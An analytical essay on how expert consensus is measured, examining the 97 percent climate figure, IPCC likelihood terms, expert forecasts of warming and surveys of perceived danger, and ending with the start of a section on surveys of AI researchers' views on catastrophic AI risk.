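The published paper combines levels 1 to 3 as endorsements and levels 5 to 7 as rejections. Readers later counted the individual levels from the data file. The economist David Friedman gives the counts in a blog post, *A Climate Falsehood You Can Check for Yourself*, and Econlib reports the same numbers.

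| Level | What the abstract does | Abstracts | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that humans are the primary cause of recent warming | 64 | 0.5% |
| 2 | States that humans are causing warming, without saying how much | 922 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 | 24.4% |
| 4 | Takes no position, or calls the human role uncertain | 7,970 | 66.7% |
| 5 | Implies that humans have had a minimal effect | 54 | 0.5% |
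| 6 | Explicitly minimizes or rejects a human role, without an amount | 15 | 0.1% |
| 7 | States that humans are causing less than half of the warming | 9 | 0.1% |

The 97.1 percent figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts counted as having a position. Levels 1 to 3 contain 3,896 endorsements, and levels 5 to 7 contain 78 rejections. Cook and colleagues also counted 40 level 4 abstracts as holding that the cause is uncertain, a number they estimated by re-examining a random 1,000 abstracts from that level. This brings the total to 4,014, of which 3,896 is 97.1 percent. Without the uncertain abstracts, the figure would be 98.0 percent.

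Those 3,896 abstracts may have accepted only the weaker proposition, that humans contribute to warming. The paper's introduction describes the consensus as the view that human activity is "very likely causing most" of the current warming, but its abstract says only that "humans are causing global warming". The rating instructions fit the weaker version. Their example for level 2 says that greenhouse gases "contribute to global climate change", and the one for level 3 says that storing carbon in soil is important for limiting it. An author who thinks that humans caused a fifth of the warming could have written either.

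The instructions set a different standard for rejections. An abstract that states a human share of 40 percent implies that humans contribute, but it belongs in level 7, with the rejections. The example for level 5 is an abstract suggesting that "a major portion" to all of the 20th century's warming could be natural, which also allows for a human contribution. An abstract could therefore count as a rejection for denying the strong proposition, even though accepting the weak one was enough for an endorsement.

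The difference between contributing to warming and being its main cause matters in a dispute over who belongs to the 97 percent. The climatologist Roy Spencer, a well-known sceptic, told the US Congress that he did, since he accepts some human influence. Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust* replies that the study's search found five of Spencer's papers, of which the raters put four in level 4 and one among the rejections. The reply is correct about Spencer, but it doesn't show that the 97 percent accept that humans cause most of the warming, because an abstract could still count as an endorsement without specifying how much of the warming is human-caused.

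### From 97 percent to 0.3 percent

*Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015) used the same data to claim that only 0.3 percent of the papers endorse the consensus, defined as the claim that most of the warming since 1950 is human-made. Monckton, one of the co-authors, explains the calculation in a comment titled *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*. The calculation starts with the 64 abstracts in level 1, removes 23 that in Monckton's view do not say "most", and divides the remaining 41 by all 11,944.

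There is some basis for removing abstracts from level 1. Hobbs read five from 1991 to 1995 that the raters had placed there and thought that only one belonged. It was by Richard Tol, an economist who later became a prominent critic of the 97 percent study. In those years, the IPCC itself was not claiming that humans had caused most of the warming. One of the other four abstracts found that greenhouse gases outweighed changes in the sun, which does not establish that they caused more than half of the warming, because the climate also varies on its own.

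Dividing by all 11,944 abstracts is much harder to defend. It counts a paper on measuring polar ice thickness as failing to endorse a claim it had no reason to discuss. By the same method, almost nobody would appear to dispute the claim either, because only 9 abstracts, or 0.08 percent, are in level 7. A figure calculated this way would be close to zero whether the experts agreed, disagreed or had never thought about the question.

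Skeptical Science proposes a better denominator for the claim that humans are the main cause of warming, counting only abstracts that put the human share above or below half. By its count, 65 of 75 such abstracts (87 percent) put the share above half, while the data file gives 64 of 73 (88 percent). Some authors also rated their own papers, based on the full text. Of the 237 self-rated papers that quantified the human share, 228 put it above half.

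| Calculation | Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | 97.1% | Of the abstracts with a position, how many say or imply that humans cause at least some warming? |
| 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | 32.6% | Of all the abstracts, how many say or imply this? |
| 64 ÷ 4,014 | 1.6% | Of the abstracts with a position, how many state that humans are the main cause? |
| 64 ÷ 11,944 | 0.5% | Of all the abstracts, how many state this? |
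| 41 ÷ 11,944 | 0.3% | How many of them state it under the stricter reading of Legates and colleagues? |
| 64 ÷ 73 | 88% | Of the abstracts that put the human share above or below half, how many put it above? |
| 228 ÷ 237 | 96% | What is that share when authors rate their full papers? |

Even if we accept all of Monckton's removals from level 1 and keep every abstract in level 7, 41 of the remaining 50 abstracts that quantify the human share, or 82 percent, put it above half. This sample is very small, though, and few of the papers outside it had any reason to estimate the human share.

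Friedman points out that more abstracts reject the dominant-cause claim than state it. All 78 abstracts in levels 5 to 7 deny, at least by implication, that humans are the main cause, and only 64 affirm it, which would make the endorsement share 45 percent (64 of 142). But this calculation counts general denials of the main-cause claim and leaves out general support for it. The 3,832 abstracts in levels 2 and 3 accept a human role without saying how large it is. If none of their authors believed that humans are the main cause, the share among abstracts with a position would be 1.6 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 97.1 percent. The abstracts alone don't show where the true share falls between those figures.

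Cook did once claim the higher figure for the stronger proposition. A 2013 article he wrote with Daniel Bedford reported that over 97 percent of the abstracts with a position endorsed the view that human emissions are "the main cause" of warming. Friedman calls this a deliberate lie. Cook replied that Friedman had left out the sentence's opening words, which limited it to the 4,014 abstracts with a position. But only 64 of those 4,014 said that humans are the main cause, so his reply does not answer the objection. The sentence was wrong, but Friedman's evidence does not establish that Cook meant to deceive. The earlier 2013 paper had already switched between saying that humans cause "most" of the warming and saying that they are "causing" it, and someone who thought of these as one position could easily have made the same mistake in good faith.

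A message posted in President Obama's name went further, saying that 97 percent of scientists agree that climate change is "real, man-made and dangerous". Monckton correctly points out that none of the seven levels measures whether an abstract calls warming dangerous.

### What an abstract leaves out

Even if nearly all climate scientists accept that humans cause warming, two-thirds of the abstracts may not mention it because, as Oreskes explains, scientists generally write about "questions that are still disputed or unanswered". The geologist James Powell made the same point with plate tectonics. Hardly any recent paper affirms that the continents move, so by the standard of Legates and colleagues, geologists would have no consensus on that.

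The trend over time fits this explanation. Hobbs calculates that the share of abstracts without a position rose from 56 percent in the early 1990s to 68 percent in 2008–2011, while the IPCC was becoming more confident. Over the same years, level 1 abstracts stayed between 1 and 2 percent of those with a position. Hobbs takes this as a sign that abstracts do not reliably show what their authors think, because agreement with "most" should have risen along with the evidence. This is a good objection to using the abstracts as a poll on the main cause of warming, and it applies equally to the 0.3 percent and 97 percent figures.

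Lynas and colleagues go further than Oreskes and count papers that take no position as agreement. Only 4 of the 2,718 climate papers in their sample rejected human-caused climate change, so they report a consensus of 99.85 percent. They argue that scientists who doubted the human role would hardly publish so many studies of the effects of climate change without raising the question. If they leave out papers without a position, as Cook and colleagues did, they get 99.53 percent. Only 19 abstracts said that humans are the primary cause of warming, and one said that humans cause less than half of it. Lynas and colleagues counted even the mention of a future emissions scenario as an explicit endorsement. We therefore learn little from the study about whether scientists agree that humans are the main cause, although its discussion refers to agreement on the "principal role" of greenhouse gases.

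*Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), a critique by a group of scientists in Israel, argues that the treatment of abstracts with no stated position is circular, because it assumes a consensus in order to measure one. Counting only the papers that endorse a human role would give about 32 percent, so the critique concludes that the abstracts show a consensus between 32 and 99.8 percent. It says neither figure is likely to be correct.

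Authors' ratings of their own papers help to narrow that range. Cook and colleagues wrote to 8,547 authors and received ratings for 2,142 papers. Of the papers whose abstracts took no position, 54 percent endorsed human-caused warming according to their authors, and most of the rest seem to have been about something else. Among all the papers that authors rated as taking a position, 97.2 percent endorsed human-caused warming, almost the same share as in the abstracts. However, only 14 percent of the authors replied, and those who cared about the consensus may have been more likely to reply.

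The critics also suspect that sceptical authors tone down their abstracts to avoid annoying reviewers. For *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, two raters scored the abstracts of 50 papers that reject the dominant-cause claim or its implications, and classified 54 percent as neutral or as implicitly accepting a human role. According to Skeptical Science, the physicist Nir Shaviv agreed that the raters had classified his abstracts correctly but said that he could not have been more explicit "because of the refereeing".

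The authors' ratings support this suspicion too. Authors rated 2,142 papers and reported 39 rejections, while the abstracts of the same papers showed 12. But endorsements also rose, from 791 to 1,342, so the share endorsing among papers that took a side fell only from 98.5 to 97.2 percent.

If the raters missed the critics' 54 percent of rejections across the whole set of abstracts, there were about 170 rejections instead of the 78 they found, and the endorsement share falls from 97 to about 95 percent. For the share to fall to 90 percent, the raters would have to have missed around 300 rejections, nearly four times as many as they found. This calculation applies to the weak proposition, that humans contribute to warming. Toned-down abstracts could matter much more for the claim that humans are the dominant cause, since an author who believes that humans caused 30 percent of the warming can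 truthfully write that they contribute to it.

Tol's objections in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) concern the rating process. He says that Cook and colleagues did not test for systematic differences between raters, did not account for many abstracts, and did not explain how they kept the raters independent. The last objection has some merit, because the raters could see each other's justifications when they disagreed, and all of them already accepted the consensus when they started. In *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, the two raters gave the same score to only 42 percent of the papers, though the critics had chosen papers likely to be hard to classify.

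Mistakes of this kind mostly move an abstract between neighbouring levels. Moving it from level 2 to level 3 does not change the 97.1 percent figure, and moving it from level 3 to level 4 barely changes it. Tol did not think better ratings would overturn the conclusion. He has written that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" the hypothesis that humans cause climate change, and he said in his comment that clarifying the procedures would make the study the best available estimate of the consensus.

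All of these studies count papers, which gives more weight to authors who publish more. Hobbs combined the rated abstracts of James Hansen, who had warned about warming since the 1980s, and Richard Lindzen, a leading sceptic. The abstracts split 19 to 3, which would be an "86 percent consensus" even though the two men disagree. Cook and colleagues also counted authors, and found that 98.4 percent of those whose abstracts took a position had endorsed the consensus. Counting authors removes the extra weight given to prolific ones, but assumes that every co-author shares the view in the abstract.

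### Specialists and other scientists

In every survey that reports both groups, climate specialists are more likely than scientists in general to agree that humans contribute to warming. Agreement rises from 82 to 97 percent in Doran and Zimmerman's survey and from 92 to 97 percent in Carlton's. In the American Meteorological Society, 73 percent of members accepted that humans have contributed to warming, compared with 93 percent of the members who were climate experts. The same pattern holds for the stronger proposition, that humans are the main cause. Myers and colleagues found agreement of 91 to 100 percent, depending on expertise, with the highest figure among confirmed experts who had each published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

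Much of the apparent conflict between surveys comes from treating unrepresentative subgroups as if they were samples of all climate scientists. Tol collected estimates of the consensus that ranged from 7 to 100 percent. The 7 percent came from a subgroup of the Verheggen survey whose members had already declared themselves unconvinced, so it does not measure agreement among climate scientists in general. Nearly a third of a similar group in Anderegg's data had no doctorate.

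Defenders of the consensus explain the pattern by saying that the people who know the evidence best are the most convinced by it. Critics could reply that doubters are less likely to enter the field or get their papers published, so some dissenters are missing from any group of frequent authors. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. The change among meteorologists is more informative, because they do not need to publish climate research to count as meteorologists. Their agreement rose from 64 percent in the 2009 study to 91 percent in the 2019 survey (SciTechDaily). Greater barriers to publishing on climate would not explain that rise, although the two surveys reached different people.

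### How many accept "more than half"?

Stenhouse and colleagues provide the clearest measure of the gap in agreement between the two propositions, because the same 124 climate experts answered for both. Seventy-eight percent said that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused. Another 10 percent thought that human and natural causes were equally important, and 6 percent said that scientists did not know enough to decide. The researchers then asked this last group whether humans had contributed at all, and nearly all said yes. In total, 93 percent therefore agreed that humans had contributed. This was 15 points more than the share who called humans the main cause, but hardly any of the difference came from experts who thought that nature was the main cause.

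This version of the claim is harder to agree with because it covers 150 years. Greenhouse gas emissions were far smaller in the 19th century, so a scientist could think that humans caused nearly all of the warming since 1950 and still hesitate to say "mostly" for the whole period.

Verheggen and colleagues used the most precise wording, which specified a period, a cause and a threshold. Among respondents who took a position, 84 percent attributed over half of the warming to greenhouse gases, rising to 89 percent among those who had published more than ten climate papers. But about 400 of the 1,868 people who returned the questionnaire gave no position on this question, and including them lowers the 84 percent to about 66 percent. The survey probably also overrepresented critics of mainstream climate science, because the researchers deliberately sought them out.

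When the researchers asked instead whether greenhouse gases had contributed the most to warming, or tied for the most, agreement rose only slightly, to 91 percent of the well-published group. This is normally a weaker proposition than "over half", since the largest of several causes may account for 40 percent. Most of those who thought greenhouse gases were the largest cause evidently also thought the gases caused over half of the warming.

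Later surveys found more agreement. The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 93 percent of 132 working Earth scientists with doctorates accepted that climate change is mostly due to human activity. Myers and colleagues surveyed scientists in 2019 and found 98.7 percent agreement among their confirmed experts. The groups and wordings differ too much to measure a trend, but we would expect a rise after the IPCC's stronger statement in 2013.

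A large majority of climate specialists agree that humans are the main cause of warming. In surveys from the early 2010s, between 78 and 93 percent agreed, depending on the wording and on how researchers counted undecided respondents. By 2019, agreement was close to unanimous. These findings come from Verheggen, Stenhouse, Pew and Myers, who asked scientists about the main cause. Anderegg's figure of 97 percent is consistent with them but is based on signatures. The studies by Oreskes, Cook and Lynas show that published rejections are rare, but only the few papers in Cook's study that quantify the human share directly address whether humans caused more than half of the warming.

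"More than half" is a cautious threshold. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that the human contribution to warming since 1951 was about as large as the total warming. A scientist who puts the human share at 55 percent is on the same side of the threshold as the IPCC in all of these surveys, but attributes almost half of the warming to causes that the panel thinks contributed very little.

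## Do climate scientists agree on how large and how dangerous warming is?

A scientist can agree with the IPCC that humans are the main cause of warming and still disagree about how much warming they have caused. The Earth's surface warmed by about 1.06°C between the late 19th century and the 2010s. A scientist who attributes 55 percent of that to humans would put their contribution at just under 0.6°C, while the IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science, from 2021, puts it at 0.8 to 1.3°C.

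The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth told Pidcock (2014), in *Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress*, that perhaps 97 percent of scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but "add any qualification like its timing or magnitude and it would change".

### How the IPCC states a magnitude

The IPCC usually gives a magnitude as a range, with a likelihood term that stands for a fixed span of probabilities.

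| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's probability range for "likely" includes its whole range for "very likely", so "very likely" is the stronger claim. Many readers don't know these definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in 2009 that members of the public took "very likely" in IPCC sentences to mean well under 90 percent, which is the bottom of the IPCC's range.

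A separate set of terms, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", has no numbers attached. Chapter authors choose a term by judging the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. The term describes how far they trust their analysis, while a likelihood term describes how probable a result is according to that analysis.

The panel's best estimate of human-caused warming is 1.07°C, with a "likely" range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. "Likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. The panel is less sure about the separate contributions than about the total. Greenhouse gases alone likely caused 1.0 to 2.0°C of warming, while other human influences, mainly reflective particles, likely cooled the surface by up to 0.8°C. Temperature measurements limit what the combined effect can be, but nobody knows exactly how much warming the particles have offset.

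### One range, several best values

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It had high confidence in the 2°C lower bound but only medium confidence in the 5°C upper bound.

If S is the sensitivity, the two ranges are separate propositions:

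- P(2.5 ≤ S ≤ 4) ≥ 0.66
- P(2 ≤ S ≤ 5) ≥ 0.90

Neither proposition implies the other. A scientist who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that S is between 2.5 and 4, and an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 5, accepts the first and rejects the second. Widening the range makes a proposition weaker, and raising the probability makes it stronger.

Experts can accept the same range and still disagree about the best value inside it. Suppose five scientists all accept the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, 2.5 to 4°C, but have best estimates of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.9°C. Only three would say that the sensitivity is probably at least 3°C, and only one would share the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. The difference matters because a given amount of carbon dioxide would eventually cause one and a half times as much warming if the sensitivity were 3.9°C as it would at 2.6°C.

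In 2013 the IPCC agreed that doubling atmospheric CO2 would likely cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, but it gave no best estimate, explaining in a footnote that the lines of evidence did not agree on one. An American panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had published the same range in 1979. The IPCC had raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 before lowering it again six years later. Scientists could agree on the range for over three decades partly because it was wide enough to include most of their differing estimates. The 2021 range is half as wide, so agreeing on it is a considerably stronger claim.

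### What IPCC authors expect by 2100

The IPCC estimates how much the planet would warm under different emissions paths, but doesn't say how likely each path is. Getting a forecast means asking IPCC authors individually, and three surveys have done so since 2021. The journal *Nature* polled the 2021 report's authors, and Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reprints the results. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, by Wynes, Davis and colleagues, surveyed IPCC authors from every report since 2018. The newspaper *The Guardian* approached senior authors from the same period, and Common Dreams (2024) summarized their answers.

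| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, October 2021 | 233 authors of the physical science report | 92 (about 40%) | 60% expect at least 3°C; over 20% expect nations to limit it to 2°C; 4% think the world might limit it to 1.5°C |
| Wynes and colleagues, late 2022 | 909 authors from all fields | 211 (23%) | 86% expect more than 2°C; the median is 2.7°C |
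| *The Guardian*, 2024 | 843 senior authors from all fields | 383 (45%) | 77% expect at least 2.5°C; nearly half expect 3°C or more; 6% expect the world to stay within 1.5°C |

Nearly all authors expect more than 1.5°C of warming, a large majority expect more than 2°C, and roughly half expect more than 3°C. They are close to a consensus that the world will miss the 2015 Paris climate agreement's more ambitious goal of 1.5°C, but they have no consensus on whether warming will reach 3°C.

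The surveys don't all test the same proposition at 3°C. Wynes and colleagues also asked for the probability of reaching it, and 58 percent of authors put that at 50 percent or more. Someone who answered exactly 50 percent is included in that group but doesn't expect 3°C. The median answer was 50 percent, which already implies that at least half of the answers were 50 percent or more, so the 58 percent figure adds only eight percentage points. Wynes and colleagues describe the *Nature* result as showing that 60 percent thought 3°C or more was "likely". In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, which is a stronger claim than *Nature* reported.

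A few respondents also misunderstood the word "maximum". Wynes and colleagues meant the highest temperature the world would probably reach by 2100, but these respondents took it to mean the most warming they could conceive of. The researchers removed two answers for this reason but kept one of 10°C. The misreading can't have been common, because most people who answered 3°C also put the chance of reaching 3°C at about even.

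Low response rates leave much more room for error. About 55 of the 92 people who answered *Nature*'s survey expected at least 3°C. The share among all 233 authors would be 24 percent if none of the 141 who didn't reply held that view, and 84 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but authors who are upset about the climate may well have been keener to answer. Wynes and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the IPCC's mix of gender, continent and field, and the averages hardly moved. Imbalances in those three characteristics therefore probably didn't distort the averages much, but the reweighting can't correct for how worried the respondents were.

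Field of expertise made a modest difference. Authors who study the effects of climate change gave a median probability of 60 percent for reaching 3°C, compared with 50 percent among physical scientists and 40 percent among those who study ways of cutting emissions. Only the difference between the effects and emissions groups was statistically significant. Estimates of the likely amount of warming did not differ significantly between fields.

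Wynes and colleagues also asked the authors they surveyed to guess their peers' average answer. Those who gave 3°C a higher probability tended to think that their peers did too, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Psychologists call this tendency the false-consensus effect. It is a reason to distrust even eminent experts when they report from experience what "most scientists" expect.

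### Forecasts of physics and of politics

How warm the planet gets by 2100 depends on how it responds to emissions, which climate scientists are experts on, and on how much people emit. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in response to the *Guardian* survey that the uncertainty over emissions is about "the decisions people choose to make", and added, "We are not experts in that". Damon Matthews, who worked on the Wynes survey, similarly told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that policy and social change will determine how quickly emissions fall.

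Two authors can therefore give the same forecast while disagreeing about both future emissions and how much warming they cause. The IPCC estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Suppose both authors start from 1.3°C of warming so far and ignore the other gases. One expects people to emit another 4 trillion tonnes and thinks each trillion adds 0.35°C. The other expects 2.5 trillion tonnes at 0.56°C each. Both add 1.4°C and answer 2.7°C, the median in the Wynes survey.

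Two authors can also agree on the science and still give different answers. If both accept the IPCC's 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of CO2, but one expects 1.5 trillion tonnes of further emissions and the other 4 trillion, they will answer about 2.0 and 3.1°C. A reader would see a scientific dispute of more than a degree, although the two disagree only about what governments will do.

The IPCC's own projections suggest that the second kind of difference is the larger. For an intermediate path of emissions, its very likely range for the end of the century is 2.1 to 3.5°C, a spread of 1.4°C that comes from the physics. Its best estimates run from 1.4°C on the lowest path to 3.6°C on the second highest, a spread of 2.2°C that comes from what people do. (The highest path reaches 4.4°C, but according to Wynes and colleagues the panel now treats it as implausible.)

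The authors' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. The median author in the Wynes survey expected the world to reach net zero, the point where people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, in 2075. In the IPCC's scenarios, reaching net zero that early corresponds to less than 2°C of warming, yet the median author expected 2.7°C. Wynes and colleagues suggest several explanations. The authors may think that the climate is more sensitive than the models indicate, or that people will emit more on the way to net zero than the scenarios allow. Some, such as specialists in ancient climates or in city planning, may not know the scenarios well. People may also answer more optimistically when asked about reaching net zero than when asked about warming. The first explanation would be a disagreement with the IPCC about physics, but the survey results don't distinguish it from the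 others.

Two scientists wrote to *Nature* to object that its poll measured opinion instead of science. Their objection is fair if a reader takes the 60 percent as a finding about the climate. A question that specified the emissions ("if people emit another 3 trillion tonnes, how much will the planet warm?") would come much closer to measuring agreement on the size of the warming.

### A very serious and dangerous threat

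In their surveys, Bray and von Storch ask climate scientists about danger as well as human causes. For *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (2016), they invited 3,879 people from lists of journal authors, institute staff and IPCC contributors, and 651 (17 percent) replied. Respondents answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 7. In the table, 7 means "very much" for the first four questions and "great" for the questions about catastrophe. The catastrophe questions were about what would happen if people did nothing to limit climate change or adapt to it.

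| Question | 1–3 | 4 | 5–7 | Of which 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convinced are you that climate change, natural or human-caused, is occurring now? | 2% | 1% | 97% | 79% |
| How convinced are you that most recent or near-future climate change is, or will be, human-caused? | 6% | 7% | 87% | 48% |
| How convinced are you that it "poses a very serious and dangerous threat to humanity"? | 9% | 6% | 86% | 46% |
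| Are extreme weather events "a major consequence of climate change"? | 27% | 15% | 58% | 15% |
| Potential for catastrophe in your country within 10 years | 52% | 17% | 31% | 5% |
| Potential for catastrophe in your country within 50 years | 23% | 15% | 62% | 22% |
| Potential for catastrophe elsewhere within 10 years | 29% | 15% | 56% | 13% |
| Potential for catastrophe elsewhere within 50 years | 7% | 6% | 87% | 46% |

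Agreement falls by about nine points between the existence claim and the cause claim, and by less than two between the cause claim and the danger claim. Bray and von Storch asked nearly identical questions in the earlier surveys, *CliSci2008* (2010) and *A survey of the perceptions of climate scientists 2013* (2014), and found a similarly small gap between cause and danger. In 2008, 35 percent of respondents chose 7 for human cause and 35 percent chose it for danger. In 2013, the figures were 43 and 42 percent.

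This doesn't show that the same people accept both claims. The threat question is about climate change from any cause, so someone who blames the sun could answer 7. Ninety-three fewer people answered the threat question than the question on cause. If none of those 93 saw a serious threat, the 86 percent would drop to 73 percent. They were probably tired, because the question came late in a very long questionnaire and about as many people left the nearby questions unanswered.

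The wording also makes agreement easy, because respondents answer "How convinced are you" while deciding for themselves what counts as "very serious". Gavin (2008), in the RealClimate blog post *A new survey of scientists*, complained that some questions in the series were not specific enough or could be read in very different ways.

When Bray and von Storch named a place and a date, the share ranged from 31 to 87 percent. That difference is far larger than the one between the answers on cause and danger. Almost half of the respondents lived in the United States, Germany or Britain, so many of them were comparing a rich country with poorer ones. Only 58 percent agreed with the claim about extreme weather, so many scientists were surer of the threat than of one of its best-known forms. They may have been thinking of rising seas or failing harvests, or they may have been reluctant to call a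 link "major" when it was still hard to measure in 2015.

Among the IPCC authors who answered *Nature*, 88 percent called global warming a "crisis", and nearly as many expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes. A later survey went to 250,000 scientists in all disciplines, and about 9,000, fewer than 4 percent, replied. One of its authors told UC San Diego that it showed scientists are "very worried", but it doesn't measure how many of those who didn't reply share that worry.

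### Who decides what is dangerous?

The word "dangerous" has a legal role in climate policy. In Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set the aim of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The article gives no temperature, only the condition that governments should act soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to be safe and for economic development to continue sustainably.

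The IPCC has declined to say how much warming is dangerous. In 2001 it wrote that science can supply evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Its projections for coral reefs illustrate why the decision depends on values. In a 2018 report, the panel projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. Two biologists may accept both figures, yet one may think 1.5°C already intolerable while the other would accept losing the reefs if that let poor countries grow faster.

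People also differ in how they treat small chances. The IPCC's very likely range for climate sensitivity leaves up to a 10 percent chance that the true value lies outside it, including some chance that it is above 5°C. Whether a chance of a few percent is tolerable depends on how much one is willing to pay to avoid a disaster that will probably not happen, and on how much weight one gives to people who will be alive in 2150.

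One can argue, however, that danger becomes an empirical question once someone states a threshold of harm. Engineers call a bridge unsafe when its load exceeds a limit in the building code, and people don't treat that as a moral judgment. In 2004, Mastrandrea and Schneider similarly took a threshold for dangerous interference with the climate from the IPCC's own assessment of harms and calculated the chance of crossing it. Under mid-range assumptions, the chance was about 45 percent with minimal controls on emissions and close to zero with the optimal policy in their model. Experts could check or dispute that calculation without discussing their values.

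Governments have since set a threshold, agreeing in Paris to hold warming "well below" 2°C. If "dangerous" means more than 2°C, then the 86 percent of IPCC authors in the Wynes survey who expect warming to exceed that level are predicting dangerous warming, whether or not they consider it dangerous themselves.

The argument works for a claim of the form "warming will exceed the level that governments have called dangerous", but it doesn't show that governments chose the right level. The climate scientist Peter Cox was disagreeing with the threshold, not with any forecast, when he told *The Guardian* that climate change will not suddenly become dangerous at 1.5°C because "it already is". The argument also doesn't work for a survey that names no threshold, such as Bray and von Storch's.

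Values matter less as the expected harm grows. Almost everyone would call a worldwide famine dangerous, so scientists who expect one will agree that warming is dangerous even if they value coral or economic growth differently. The 86 percent in the Bray and von Storch survey may have expected harm well above most people's threshold for danger.

### Where agreement falls

Stephen Farnsworth and Robert Lichter asked the same group of scientists whether warming is happening, what causes it, how large it is and how dangerous it is. In 2007, they received answers from 489 members of American scientific societies and other established Earth scientists, nearly half of those eligible. The Journalist's Resource reports the results.

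| Claim | Share accepting | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperatures have risen over the past century | 97% | |
| Human-induced greenhouse warming is now occurring | 84% | −13 points |
| There is at least an even chance of a further 2°C in the next 50 to 100 years | 56% | −28 points |
| The effects will rate 8 or more on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 10 (catastrophic) | 41% | −15 points |

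The first drop in agreement mostly reflects uncertainty about the evidence rather than values. Only 5 percent denied that human-induced warming was occurring, while 12 percent said they didn't know.

Agreement drops most on the size of the warming. Another 2°C after 2007 would bring the total to nearly 3°C, and IPCC authors were still split roughly in half over that level fifteen years later. The scientists may have disagreed about the climate's sensitivity or about future emissions. Both are factual questions, but climate scientists have no special knowledge of future emissions.

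The size of the last drop depends on which ratings count as accepting the danger claim. Another 44 percent of the scientists gave ratings from 4 to 7, which the published summary calls "moderate danger", and 13 percent gave 3 or less. If ratings of 4 or more count, 85 percent accepted the danger claim, one percentage point more than accepted the cause claim. The scale ran from "trivial" to "catastrophic", and the researchers supplied the label "danger".

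Bray and von Storch found much more alarm than Farnsworth and Lichter, with 72 percent choosing one of the top two answers out of seven, compared with 41 percent choosing one of the top three out of ten. These answers cover about the same part of each scale, so different cut-offs don't explain the gap. Bray and von Storch's survey took place eight years later, reached people who work more directly on climate, and asked how sure they were of a threat instead of how severe the effects would be. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

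Scientists probably disagree about severity partly because they disagree about magnitude. Academics were more likely than scientists in government or business to expect a large rise in temperature, and more likely to expect severe consequences. To find out how much of the disagreement about severity comes from values, a researcher would have to ask each scientist for concrete estimates, such as deaths, lost crops and flooded cities, and compare the severity ratings of scientists who gave the same estimates. Any remaining differences would come from their values or from how they understood the scale.

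Climate scientists differ most clearly in their values over what scientists should do about the danger. Among Bray and von Storch's respondents, 86 percent saw a very serious threat, but only 63 percent leaned towards saying that climate scientists have a responsibility to tell the public how concerned to be. Two-thirds of the IPCC authors who answered *Nature*'s survey engaged in climate advocacy, but nearly three-quarters thought that the IPCC should refrain from it.

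## How many AI researchers agree that advanced AI could be dangerous?

AI researchers have no equivalent of the climate temperature record, but several surveys have asked them whether AI could do enormous harm, or how much attention that possibility deserves, without asking for a probability.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues) reports a poll of specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues) reports a survey of authors from six leading conferences and journals, run by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the long-term prospects of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group that includes people who apply AI in other sciences. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and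 P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put common objections to AI safety work to a much smaller group of graduate students, engineers and published authors.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Replies (response rate) | What researchers accepted or answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Mid-2022 | 327 (about 5%) | It is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | 36% |
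| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 (about 15%) | Society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now | 70% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (7.6%) | Existential risk, in reply to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (7.6%) | The benefits of AI outweigh the risks or balance them | 87% |
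| Field | Before late January 2025 | 111 (about 10%) | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |

The last figure appears as 78 percent in the abstract of Field's paper and as 77 percent in its results.

These surveys are out of date. The most recent answers are nearly two years old, and Michael and colleagues collected theirs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which changed many researchers' expectations of how fast AI would progress.

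### Attention, plausibility and ranking

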